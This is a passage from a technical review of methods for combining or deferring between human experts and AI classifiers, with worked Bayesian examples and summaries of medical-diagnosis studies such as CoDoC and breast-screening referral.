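Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, built a system that gives each expert and the classifier a weight on each case and combines their answers. It needs to know which group a case belongs to only during training. One fair version averages the loss within each group before adding the groups together, so that a small group counts as much as a large one. The other minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. They tested both on finding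 offensive posts on Twitter, where the groups were posts in African-American English and all other posts. They simulated 20 experts, 15 of whom were less accurate on African-American English, and also collected real answers from 170 people recruited online, who labelled 1,471 posts.

| Experts | System | All posts (%) | African-American English (%) | Other posts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Classifier alone | 89 | 96 | 86 |
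| | Deferral, no fairness aim | 92 | 97 | 89 |
| | Groups count equally | 94 | 98 | 92 |
| | Worst group first | 98 | 97 | 98 |
| Real | Classifier alone | 78 | 80 | 76 |
| | Deferral, no fairness aim | 85 | 83 | 87 |
| | Groups count equally | 84 | 81 | 87 |
| | Worst group first | 85 | 83 | 87 |

With simulated experts, the fair versions were also the most accurate overall. This is weak evidence that fairness does not reduce accuracy, because the ordinary version could have used the same weights and reached 98% too. Its training evidently did not find the best solution.

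With real people, the fair versions made no significant difference. Deferral itself raised accuracy by 11 points on other posts but by only 3 on posts in African-American English, so accuracy on the African-American English posts went from four points higher than on other posts to four points lower. The standard errors are two to five points, so this reversal could be chance. Most participants were better on one kind of post than the other. Of the 170, 92 were better on other posts, by 8.5 points on average, and 75 were better on African-American English, by 7.1.

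The system had trouble using those differences because each person had labelled only 50 to 100 posts. When Keswani and colleagues limited how many people the system could consult on each post, it needed about 60 to match the classifier alone. To correct for differences of this size, a hospital would need much longer records for each expert, with enough cases from each group of patients.

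## Combining an expert's answer with the AI's

Deferral uses one answer per case. If the expert decides, the system ignores the classifier's probabilities, and if the classifier decides, nobody asks the expert. The alternative is to merge both answers. This requires an expert's reading of every merged case, so it costs more than deferral unless a person has to read every case anyway. A hospital can also merge answers only on the cases it would have deferred, where it would already be paying for the expert's reading.

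### Merging two answers with Bayes' rule

Suppose the classifier gives each possible answer $k$ a probability $P(Y = k \mid x)$, and expert $e$ then answers $m$. Bayes' rule updates the classifier's probabilities:

$$P(Y = k \mid x, m) \propto P(M_e = m \mid Y = k, x)\, P(Y = k \mid x).$$

The factor $P(M_e = m \mid Y = k, x)$ is how often she answers $m$ when the record is $x$ and the truth is $k$. It is hard to estimate because it can differ for every record. Kerrigan and colleagues simplify it by assuming that, given the true answer, the expert's answer is independent of the classifier's output. The factor then becomes an entry in her confusion matrix, $\phi_e(m \mid k)$, which the hospital can estimate from her past answers. The system multiplies and rescales so that the results sum to 1:

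$$P(Y = k \mid x, m) = \frac{\phi_e(m \mid k)\, P(Y = k \mid x)}{\sum_j \phi_e(m \mid j)\, P(Y = j \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the classifier gives a patient a 0.3 probability of disease, and the expert says "disease". She says this for 90% of people who have the disease and 20% of those who don't. Multiplying the classifier's probabilities by these rates gives $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$ for disease and $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$ for no disease. The combined probability of disease is therefore $0.27/(0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66$. If she had said "healthy", it would have been $0.03/(0.03 + 0.56) = 0.05$.

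Before she answers, the probability that she will be right on this case is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.83$. Once she has answered, it is 0.66 if she said "disease" and 0.95 if she said "healthy". A clinic could order another test after the first answer and send the patient home after the second, which it couldn't justify from the 0.83 alone.

In this example, the final answer is the expert's whichever answer she gives, so deferral would have produced the same decisions. Merging and deferral also give the same decisions on any other yes-or-no question with a single expert, unless she is so unreliable that the opposite of her answer is the best guess. For a given record, the final answer under Bayes' rule is hers if $q_e(x)$ is above $p(x)$ and the classifier's otherwise, whatever she says. Merging therefore improves the stated probability but doesn't produce more correct answers than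 deferral.

With three or more possible answers, merging can also improve accuracy by selecting an answer that neither the classifier nor the expert chose. Suppose the classifier gives eczema a probability of 0.50, psoriasis 0.45 and ringworm 0.05, and the expert says "ringworm". She gives that answer for 80% of ringworm cases, but also for 30% of psoriasis cases and 5% of eczema cases. Multiplying each probability by the matching rate gives 0.025 for eczema, 0.135 for psoriasis and 0.04 for ringworm. Dividing by their sum gives psoriasis a probability of about 0.68. Deferral could only have returned eczema or ringworm, both of which are probably wrong.

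Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on real crowdworkers' answers, one per image. On the CIFAR-10H photographs, people were wrong on 4.62% of images, a classifier on 6.10%, and the merged answers on 2.85%. On the distorted photographs of ImageNet-16H, people were wrong on 9.99%, a classifier on 11.1%, and the merged answers on 6.62%. In both cases, merging people's answers with those of a less accurate classifier made them more accurate.

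These gains depend on calibration. In one experiment, Kerrigan and colleagues made a classifier more or less confident without changing any of its top answers. When the classifier was very overconfident, the person's answer almost never outweighed a probability near 1, so the error rate of the merged answers approached the classifier's own. The error rate approached the person's when the classifier was very underconfident. The researchers also merged the person's answer with the classifier's top answer alone, without its probabilities, but this did not produce a useful combination on CIFAR-10H.

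### When the expert and the classifier make the same mistakes

Like the confusion-matrix estimate of $q_e(x)$, this formula treats the expert's answer as independent evidence, so it counts some evidence twice if she and the classifier tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose the classifier gave the patient a 0.3 probability of disease because of a faint shadow on the scan. The expert wrongly flags 20% of healthy people overall, but half of the healthy people who have such a shadow. The product for no disease is then $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$ instead of 0.14, and the probability of disease after she says "disease" is $0.27/0.62 = 0.44$. The best answer changes from "disease" to "healthy". In the extreme case, where her answer rests only on information that the classifier has already used perfectly, the probability should stay at 0.3 whatever she says.

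The problem grows with the number of experts. If a second expert with the same error rates also says "disease", the formula raises the probability from 0.66 to 0.90. But if the second expert always agrees with the first, the second answer adds no information and the probability should stay at 0.66.

Human and classifier errors were only weakly related on the photographs that Kerrigan and colleagues used. When they combined two classifiers instead of a human and a classifier, the result was often no better than the better classifier alone. They suspect that the two classifiers' predictions were too similar.

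One remedy is to estimate the correlation and include it in the model. Trick and Rothkopf (2021) did this in *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* for sources that each give a probability for every answer. Their model includes independent sources as a special case. A radiologist usually gives a single diagnosis, so a system that uses her diagnosis in this way has to infer how likely she thought the alternatives were.

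### Deciding whether to ask another person

Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025) built a model of this kind in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* and used it to decide which experts to consult. In their example, a hospital wants the majority vote of its five radiologists on every X-ray but can't afford five readings of each. The system tries to predict the majority vote while consulting as few radiologists as possible.

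The model gives each expert a hidden probability for every possible answer, and her vote is a random draw from those probabilities. After a logarithmic transformation, the hidden probabilities of all the experts and the known probabilities of the classifier follow one joint normal distribution. Its correlations describe who tends to agree with whom. The system learns them as it goes, from the votes it has collected on earlier cases. For each new case it does the following:

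1. Simulate the missing votes many times, given the classifier's output and any votes already in, and count how often each answer wins.
2. Stop if the chance of predicting the wrong winner is below a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise, work out for each remaining expert how uncertain the result would be, on average, after she voted. Ask the one who would leave the least uncertainty, then return to step 1.

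If radiologist A has said "disease" and B almost always agrees with A, the system can predict B's vote without asking. Asking C provides more information, because C's votes are harder to predict from A's.

The tests with real doctors used 810 chest X-rays with readings from five radiologists, and 2,139 images of colon tissue with readings from three pathologists. The system predicted every majority vote correctly after asking an average of 2.55 of the five radiologists, or 1.58 of the three pathologists. An adapted version of an earlier method, which doesn't model correlations between particular experts, needed an average of 3.16 and 1.82. A five-person vote on a yes-or-no question isn't certain until three people agree, so waiting for certainty would take at least three readings per X-ray.

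The system also needed fewer radiologists as it processed more cases. With a 1% error threshold, it queried an average of 2.56 radiologists per X-ray on the first 50 in a run of 250, and 1.57 on the last 50. In a further test, Kelly and colleagues simulated experts using real annotators' answers, and the images suddenly became noisier halfway through. The system, which used only the 50 most recent cases, queried more experts until it had adjusted, and made no errors.

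"No errors" here means agreement with the majority vote. If most of the radiologists miss a tumour, the system is scored as correct for predicting their answer. The system therefore reduces the number of readings needed at a hospital that already trusts its panel, but it can't make the panel more accurate. The number of correlations the model has to learn also grows quickly with the number of possible answers. With one classifier and five experts, it is 15 for a yes-or-no question and 1,431 for a question with ten possible answers.

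### The hybrid confirmation tree

The hybrid confirmation tree is a much simpler method that requires no estimates. A person and an AI system answer the same yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides.

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) calculate how accurate this is when everyone's errors are independent. Let $h$ be the accuracy of each person and $a$ the accuracy of the AI. The final answer is right if both of the first two are right, or if one of them is right and the second person sides with the right one:

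$$ha + h(1-a)h + (1-h)ah.$$

With $h = 0.85$ and $a = 0.90$, this is $0.765 + 0.072 + 0.115 = 0.952$. The first person and the AI disagree on 22% of cases, so the tree needs 1.22 human readings per case. Suppose instead that two people of the same ability vote, and a third votes only to break a tie. They would be right 93.9% of the time and need about 2.26 readings per case.

Shared errors make the tree less accurate, so it works best when the people don't think too much alike. Suppose both people and the AI get the same 5% of cases wrong, and their errors on the rest are independent. If each person is still right 85% of the time and the AI 90%, the tree's accuracy falls from 95.2% to 93.0%. If the second person always gives the same answer as the first, the tree always ends with the first person's answer and is right only 85% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

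Berger and colleagues applied the tree to existing human answers in six datasets: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasting, one on spotting deepfake videos and one on predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions, but it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets. People's answers were more closely related to one another's than to the AI's in five of the datasets, and the AI was more accurate than the people, so overruling it often made decisions worse. On these tasks, the case for the tree is that a person approves every decision, which law or public trust may require.

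### The tree compared with AI advice

Most systems that leave the final decision to a person show her the AI's answer before she decides. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared this arrangement with the tree on ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by real people, including dermatologists and doctors who perform colonoscopies. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled difference was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

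The two methods differ in how they resolve disagreements between a person and the AI, which occurred in about a third of cases. The table gives the percentage of these disagreements that ended in the right answer.

| | Person sees the AI's advice | Second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 34 | 71 |
| AI was wrong | 80 | 47 |

People who had already formed an opinion usually kept it, whether or not the AI was right. They therefore resisted bad advice but also ignored much of the good advice. A second person had no opinion to defend and sided with a correct AI twice as often. The AI was right in more than half of the disagreements, so the tree did better than advice. If an AI were wrong in most disagreements, advice would probably do better.

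Explaining the AI's answers didn't remove the gap. In the 16 comparisons where the AI's advice came with explanations, the tree was more accurate in 11, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. The three where it was less accurate all involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task unaided people got right only 51% of the time, so their answers were useless for breaking ties.

However, the tree used more human labour, because it needed a second person on 22% to 49% of cases, while advice needed only one person per case. A fairer test would let the people with AI advice get a second opinion equally often. The second opinion can also come from the strongest member of the team. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, weak performers did 17 points better with the tree than with AI advice when a strong performer broke the ties, but about one point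 worse when another weak performer did.

The tree needs no training data and no estimate of $q_e(x)$, so it is a good baseline for methods that need them. A learned system should have to beat it with the same number of human readings. This can be impossible when all the accuracies are known and the same on every case. If errors are independent and the accuracies are 0.85 for each person and 0.90 for the AI, Bayes' rule also picks the answer two people agree on over the AI's, because the AI then has only a 0.22 chance of being right. An estimate becomes valuable when confidence varies. If the AI gives "disease" a calibrated probability of 0.99 on a particular scan and two such people both say "healthy", the probability of disease is still 0.76, but the tree would return "healthy".

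### Finding the cases where a person adds information

The tree asks a person about every case. A hospital could save time by finding out where people know something the algorithms don't. The test on emergency patients in the first section did this by pairing patients with identical risk-score items, but no two X-rays are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for groups of cases that no available algorithm can tell apart. In such a group $S$, every algorithm $f$ in a chosen family has almost no relationship with the outcome:

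$$|\text{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number. The system then checks whether people's answers are related to the outcome within the group. If they are, it fits a simple curve there that predicts the outcome from the person's answer. If they aren't, it leaves the person out.

Suppose the algorithms can't distinguish between 100 patients, half of whom are ill. A doctor says "ill" for 70% of the sick patients and 30% of the healthy ones. Without her answers, the best prediction is a 0.5 probability of illness for everyone, with an average squared error of 0.25. With her answers, the prediction becomes 0.7 for patients she calls ill and 0.3 for the rest, and the error falls to 0.21. Alur and colleagues prove that the improvement is at least four times the squared covariance between her answer and the outcome, minus $2\alpha$. Here the covariance is 0.10,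 so when $\alpha$ is zero the guaranteed improvement is 0.04, the same as the actual improvement.

They applied the method to 500 chest X-rays, eight algorithms from a public competition and three real radiologists. The reference label was the majority vote of five other radiologists. The radiologists were no better overall than the algorithms at diagnosing a collapsed lung. But on 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), all eight algorithms diagnosed a collapsed lung, while the three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients who didn't have one. All three radiologists also scored higher than every algorithm on a measure of correlation between answers and outcomes for these X-rays.

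That result isn't enough reason for the hospital to defer those 148 cases to a radiologist. An algorithm that gives everyone the same answer scores zero on that measure, so any useful information beats it. The published rates fit a group of 106 patients with a collapsed lung and 42 without, which would mean the algorithms were right on 106 cases, two of the radiologists on 107 and the third on 97. If all errors are equally serious, deferring would have gained one correct answer or lost nine, depending on the radiologist. The radiologists' answers are more useful as evidence than as final decisions. Of all 148 patients, 72% had a collapsed lung, but the share was 49% among those the first radiologist said didn't have one. That difference could justify another test.

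In a second experiment, people looked at photographs of teams and guessed whether each team had solved an escape-room puzzle. The best of the four groups of people was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 70.7% for an algorithm. But answers from three of the groups helped to predict the outcome among photographs that the algorithm scored alike.

### Correcting an answer before using it

An expert's answers can also be useful when they are predictably wrong. A confusion matrix can correct for this in diagnoses, as when the expert's answer of "ringworm" indicated psoriasis. Measurements need a different kind of correction. If an expert's tumour measurements are always 2 mm too large, a deferral system that uses them unchanged might not consult her, even though subtracting 2 mm would make them exactly right.

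Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, have the system choose a correction before it pays for the answer, then apply it when the answer arrives. If the system's own prediction is $h$ and the expert answers $M$, the final prediction is

$$\hat{Y} = M + \Delta(M - h).$$

The correction $\Delta$ is a function of how far the expert's answer is from the system's. In the experiments it is a cubic curve, so it can subtract a constant, shrink large disagreements, or both. For example, if $h$ is 14 mm, $M$ is 20 mm and $\Delta$ is always −2, the final prediction is 18 mm. Choosing the function in advance lets the system estimate how useful the corrected answer will be before deciding whether to ask the expert.

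The system learns the correction and the expert's value at the same time, so early predictions may be poor only because the correction is unfinished. If the system attributes the errors to the expert and stops asking her, it gets no more data to improve the correction. Montreuil and colleagues therefore bound the total error that learning the correction can cause, and allow for it when estimating each expert's value. They also add a bonus for experts whose value is uncertain. Under their assumptions, the extra loss compared with the best possible choices grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases.

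On one artificial data stream and three weather data streams, the method's cost, including fees, was 1.7% to 7.3% lower than that of the best of seven methods that use experts' answers unchanged. As the fee rose on one stream, the share of cases on which the method bought an answer fell from 96% to 0.1%. But the "experts" were simulated sensors and machine-learning models, whose biases are probably steadier than a person's. The method also needs the true value after every case, which a hospital rarely has.

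### When a combination beats its better member

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) names two conditions for it. The person and the AI must each be right more often when more confident, and they must make different errors.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out the mathematics. In their model, the person and the AI each give every possible answer a score. Let $a_H$ and $a_M$ be how far the true answer's score is above the others on average for the person and the AI, in units of random variation. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their random variation. The accuracy of the ideal combination increases with a number $r$, and their formula for it can be rearranged as

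$$r^2 = a_M^2 + \frac{(a_H - \rho\, a_M)^2}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

For the AI alone, $r$ is $a_M$. The fraction can't be negative, so an ideal combination is never less accurate than the AI, and by symmetry never less accurate than the person. The gain depends on the correlation and on how close the two are in ability. For example, if an AI is right 92% of the time on a yes-or-no question and the correlation is 0.2, adding a person who is also right 92% of the time raises accuracy to about 97%. Adding a person who is right 76% of the time raises it only to 93%, and if the correlation is 0.5, that person adds nothing.

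Steyvers and colleagues use a stricter definition of complementarity, in which a person and an AI must beat both a pair of people and a pair of AIs. If two AIs have a correlation of 0.6 with each other and 0.2 with the person, the AI's $a_M$ can be up to 45% larger than $a_H$ before a second AI becomes the better partner. The limit falls to 7% if the correlation with the person is 0.5. In tests on 4,800 distorted photographs with answers from people, human–AI pairs beat the other pairs under some conditions, even when people and AI differed in accuracy. Asking people whether their confidence was low, medium or high improved the combination further.

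In practice, a person often combines the two answers in her head rather than by the mathematically ideal method. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, where the researchers work, combinations were more promising when people alone outperformed the AI and when the task was to create content.

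This fits the tree experiments, where people who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time. Such reluctance makes the combined result worse than the AI's alone when the AI is the better of the two, and does less damage when the person is better. The finding is evidence against relying on people to weigh AI advice well, but it provides little evidence about merging separate answers with a formula.

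People may also need practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them afterwards whether they had been right. There was tentative evidence that results were better in studies that gave this feedback. In studies where people saw explanations of the AI's answers, people and AI together did better than either alone if people also received feedback, and worse if they didn't. Other differences between the studies could explain these patterns, so the paper recommends experiments that vary feedback directly.

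More recent evidence favours combining separate answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed medical professionals and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because the professionals and the AI systems made different errors. Adding one AI model to a group of people improved the group's diagnoses, as did adding a person to a group of AI models.

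## Evidence from medical diagnosis

Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease. A reader who calls every scan healthy is right on 90% of them but misses every ill patient. A second reader flags 90% of the ill patients (sensitivity 0.90) and clears 85% of the healthy ones (specificity 0.85), so she is right on $0.1 \times 0.90 + 0.9 \times 0.85 = 85.5\%$ of scans. A system that compared only their probabilities of being right would choose the first reader.

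The order reverses if a missed disease is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If each false alarm counts as a loss of 1, his misses give an average loss of $0.1 \times 20 = 2.0$ per scan. She misses disease in 1% of all patients and raises false alarms on 13.5%, for an average loss of $0.01 \times 20 + 0.135 = 0.335$ per scan.

### Deferring by cost

The correctness probability $q_e(x)$ adds both kinds of right answer together, so it can't show that one of these readers is far more useful. A medical system also needs the probability of disease, $\pi(x)$, and the expert's sensitivity $s_e(x)$ and specificity $t_e(x)$ on cases like this one. If a miss costs as much as $C$ false alarms, the expected cost of her answer is

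$$C\,\pi(x)\bigl(1 - s_e(x)\bigr) + \bigl(1 - \pi(x)\bigr)\bigl(1 - t_e(x)\bigr).$$

The classifier's expected loss is $C\,\pi(x)$ if it clears the patient and $1 - \pi(x)$ if it flags the patient, so it should give the answer with the lower loss. The system defers to the expert when the expert's expected loss, plus a penalty for using the expert's time, is lower still. The table uses $C = 20$, no penalty, and the colleague's sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.85.

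| Probability of disease | Classifier's cheaper answer | Cost of that answer | Cost of the expert's answer | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Clear | 0.020 | 0.152 | Classifier |
| 2% | Clear | 0.400 | 0.187 | Expert |
| 10% | Flag | 0.900 | 0.335 | Expert |
| 50% | Flag | 0.500 | 1.075 | Classifier |

Comparing $q_e(x)$ with $p(x)$ would give the opposite decision in the last three rows. At a 2% risk of disease, for example, the classifier is right 98% of the time and the expert 85%, but the classifier's errors are all missed diseases. With errors weighted this way, the classifier should clear patients whose risk is below about 0.8%, flag those above about 30%, and refer everyone in between to the expert.

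Sensitivity is hard to estimate for one person because it can be measured only on patients who have the disease. If six women in 1,000 have breast cancer, a radiologist who has read 5,000 screening scans has seen about 30 cancers. If her true sensitivity is 85%, an estimate from those 30 cases would have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, and estimates for each type of cancer would have larger errors. This is probably one reason the large medical studies of deferral model an average clinician.

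### CoDoC and past readings by real clinicians

Tests with simulated clinicians, such as the HAM10000 and CheXpert tests, provide the weakest evidence. Stronger evidence comes from studies in which researchers run a classifier on cases that real clinicians have already read, then calculate what a deferral rule would have achieved. The human errors in these studies are real, but clinicians may behave differently once a system chooses their cases, and only a prospective study can measure that.

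Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, used past readings to test CoDoC, a system that adds deferral to a classifier without retraining it. Hospitals often can't change a classifier because its manufacturer or the regulator requires it to stay fixed. CoDoC works as follows:

1. Collect a set of tuning cases, each with the classifier's score, the clinician's opinion and the true answer.
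2. Estimate how the scores are distributed for each combination of opinion and true answer, and smooth the resulting curves.
3. At each score, calculate how sensitivity and specificity would change if the clinician answered instead of the classifier.
4. Weight the change in sensitivity by $\lambda$ and the change in specificity by $1 - \lambda$. Defer at scores where the weighted total favours the clinician.

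A hospital can calculate $\lambda$ if it knows its costs. The expected cost across all patients is lowest when $\lambda/(1-\lambda) = C\pi/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is now the share of patients who are ill. For the clinic above, the right-hand side is $20 \times 0.1/0.9 = 2.2$, so $\lambda$ is about 0.69.

Smoothing matters because a tuning set may contain only a few dozen cancers, so many cut-offs look equally good on the tuning cases and some do badly on new ones. Dvijotham and colleagues found that their smoothed method and a direct search for cut-offs gave nearly identical results with large tuning sets, but that the smoothed method did better with a small one.

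CoDoC predicts how well a typical clinician does on cases with a given classifier score. It uses neither the image nor the reader's identity, so two scans with the same score always get the same decision, whoever reads them. The table gives sensitivity and specificity as percentages. Two CoDoC results in the same row come from different settings.

| Cases | Clinicians | Classifier alone | With CoDoC |
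|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, deferral to double reading | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 95.1 or 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US mammograms from a site new to the classifier | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 56.9 / 87.5 or 50.0 / 91.2 |
| New York mammograms, different classifier | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |

The UK test set had 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two radiologists normally read each UK mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC cut the number of human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7, and in one setting it still slightly beat double reading on both measures.

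The setting with 71.0% sensitivity is harder to judge. Dvijotham and colleagues counted its specificity as no worse than the clinicians' because they allowed a margin of five percentage points. Per 1,000 women, it would find about 0.5 more cancers but raise about ten more false alarms, so it is an improvement only if missing one cancer is worse than raising about 18 false alarms.

The New York sensitivity result is based on only about 30 cancers, so missing one more would have lowered sensitivity by more than three percentage points. The gain in specificity is much more certain because it comes from about 7,000 healthy women.

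At the US site in the middle row, the classifier was less accurate than in the UK, but CoDoC still beat both the classifier and the radiologists while roughly halving the number of readings. Dvijotham and colleagues had tuned the deferral rule on local cases for this test. In a further test, tuning on 40 local cases was enough for CoDoC to beat both. A hospital therefore needs some readings of its own, though possibly not many.

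CoDoC also worked for UK radiologists whose readings weren't in the tuning data. It improved sensitivity, specificity or both for each of them, with average gains of 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity. A model of the average clinician can evidently work for a whole group of colleagues. Nobody tested a version that modelled each reader separately, so we can't tell how much more accurate that would have been.

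*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) applies a similar decision model to liver scans to assess fibrosis. It reports that the system cut the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI was better at early fibrosis, a difference that a single score for both stages would hide.

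### Decision referral in breast screening

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) uses an even simpler rule. A classifier gives each mammogram a score between 0 and 1. The system calls the mammogram normal if the score is below a lower threshold and suspicious if it is above an upper threshold. A radiologist decides the rest. The system makes no prediction about the radiologist, and the researchers consider human accuracy only when choosing the two thresholds, by checking how accurate the classifier and radiologists together would be on past cases.

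The data came from eight German screening sites. Each mammogram had decisions from two anonymous radiologists, which Leibig and colleagues averaged. They trained the classifier and set the thresholds at six sites, then tested the system on other women from those sites and on 82,851 mammograms from the remaining two. At those two sites, referral raised sensitivity from 87.2% to 89.8% and specificity from 93.4% to 94.3%, and the classifier correctly cleared 63% of the mammograms. The classifier alone was less accurate than the radiologists, with 84.6% sensitivity and 91.3% specificity. Referral still improved the results because the classifier was more accurate than the radiologists on the mammograms it scored with confidence.

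Leibig and colleagues reported several pairs of thresholds, and the best pair depends on the costs. The table shows some of their results from the new sites, with the cost per 1,000 women if six of them have cancer. As before, a false alarm has a cost of 1.

| System | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Cost if a miss costs 20 | Cost if a miss costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2 | 93.4 | 81 | 219 |
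| Referral, main setting | 89.8 | 94.3 | 69 | 179 |
| Referral, fewer false alarms | 86.8 | 95.9 | 57 | 199 |
| Referral, more cancers found | 91.5 | 93.0 | 80 | 172 |

Every setting does better than the radiologist whichever of the two weights is given to a missed cancer, but the best setting depends on the weight. Screening programmes would need to agree on that weight before they could choose a setting.

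The sensitivities are higher than they would be in practice because the data included only cancers that screening had found, which left out any that both radiologists missed. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept all the classifier's confident decisions, including the wrong ones.

An AI's low confidence on a case doesn't guarantee that a person will do better. *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, an AuntMinnie article about another hybrid system for mammograms, quotes one of the system's developers as saying that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was uncertain about. Deferring to radiologists still helps if the AI's accuracy falls further than theirs on those examinations.

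Thresholds also don't always transfer to new hospitals. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes running Google's mammography classifier at 12 UK sites without affecting patients' care. The data from these sites differed enough from the earlier data that the thresholds needed recalibrating. A deferral rule built on the old scores would have needed recalibrating too.

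### Which radiologists benefit from AI help

Many hospitals use AI to advise radiologists instead of replacing some of their readings, and might hope to predict from a radiologist's record whether the advice will help her. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested this with 140 radiologists, 324 patients and 15 findings on chest X-rays. The radiologists stated the probability of each finding with and without the AI's predictions. The researchers measured error as the distance between the stated probability and the reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100.

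The effect of AI help ranged from a 1.3-point increase in a radiologist's average error to a 1.4-point decrease. Some of that range is due to chance, because each radiologist read only 60 patients' X-rays, under two or four conditions. After a statistical adjustment for chance, the half of the radiologists who benefited most still improved by 0.47 points on average, while the other half got worse by 0.36.

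Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit more from AI assistance, either individually or combined in one model. The group predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and the group predicted to benefit less improved by 0.09.

When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' error without AI on some cases and their benefit from AI on others, they found no statistically significant relationship between the two. When they measured both on the same cases, radiologists appeared to gain about 0.36 points from AI help for each extra point of error without it. This came from reusing the cases, because someone who has bad luck on a set of cases without AI will usually do better on them the second time, with or without help.

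Anyone who builds a correctness model can make the same mistake. If a hospital picks the radiologists with the lowest scores on 50 cases, gives them a new tool and retests them on those cases, their scores will tend to rise even if the tool is useless.

The AI's errors mattered more. Radiologists benefited more when the AI's prediction was closer to the truth, across all findings combined and on half of the individual findings. The results therefore support predicting where the AI is likely to be wrong. A radiologist's record may still be useful for deferral, because her accuracy without AI is a different quantity from how much AI improves it.

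### How clinicians respond to AI advice

More recent studies have looked at what clinicians do when the AI disagrees with them. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of breast images, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The estimate was deliberately wrong in half of the cases each resident saw. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions about what to do next.

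| Residents | AI estimate right | AI estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First three years | 77.3 | 45.3 |
| Last two years | 90.7 | 89.3 |

For cancers, wrong estimates cut the junior residents' accuracy from 92% to 48%. Experience clearly helped, although it predicted nothing in Yu and colleagues' study. The two results are compatible. Yu and colleagues compared practising radiologists, half of whom had more than six years' experience, and averaged over good and bad advice. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues compared trainees before and after a specialised rotation and looked separately at bad advice. Their study was also small and artificial, with cases written by a language model and correct answers decided by two radiologists.

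When an AI defers a case to a junior doctor, its own answer is often wrong. If the hospital still shows her that answer, her accuracy without AI could greatly overstate her chance of being right when the answer is wrong, because it may mislead her. The hospital could avoid this problem by withholding the AI's answer until she has given her own.

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult cases of hormone disorders, then saw an AI's suggestions and could change their answers. They corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses. They also changed some right diagnoses to wrong ones, but every doctor's accuracy improved overall. With the AI's help, their first-choice diagnoses were right 48% to 56% of the time. The AI alone was right 57% of the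 time, so all five would have done better by always accepting its answer. This matches the meta-analysis in which human–AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the human alone and the AI alone.

AI advice can still help physicians make the right diagnosis. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), a randomised study, physicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. The adjusted difference was 12.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 22.6).

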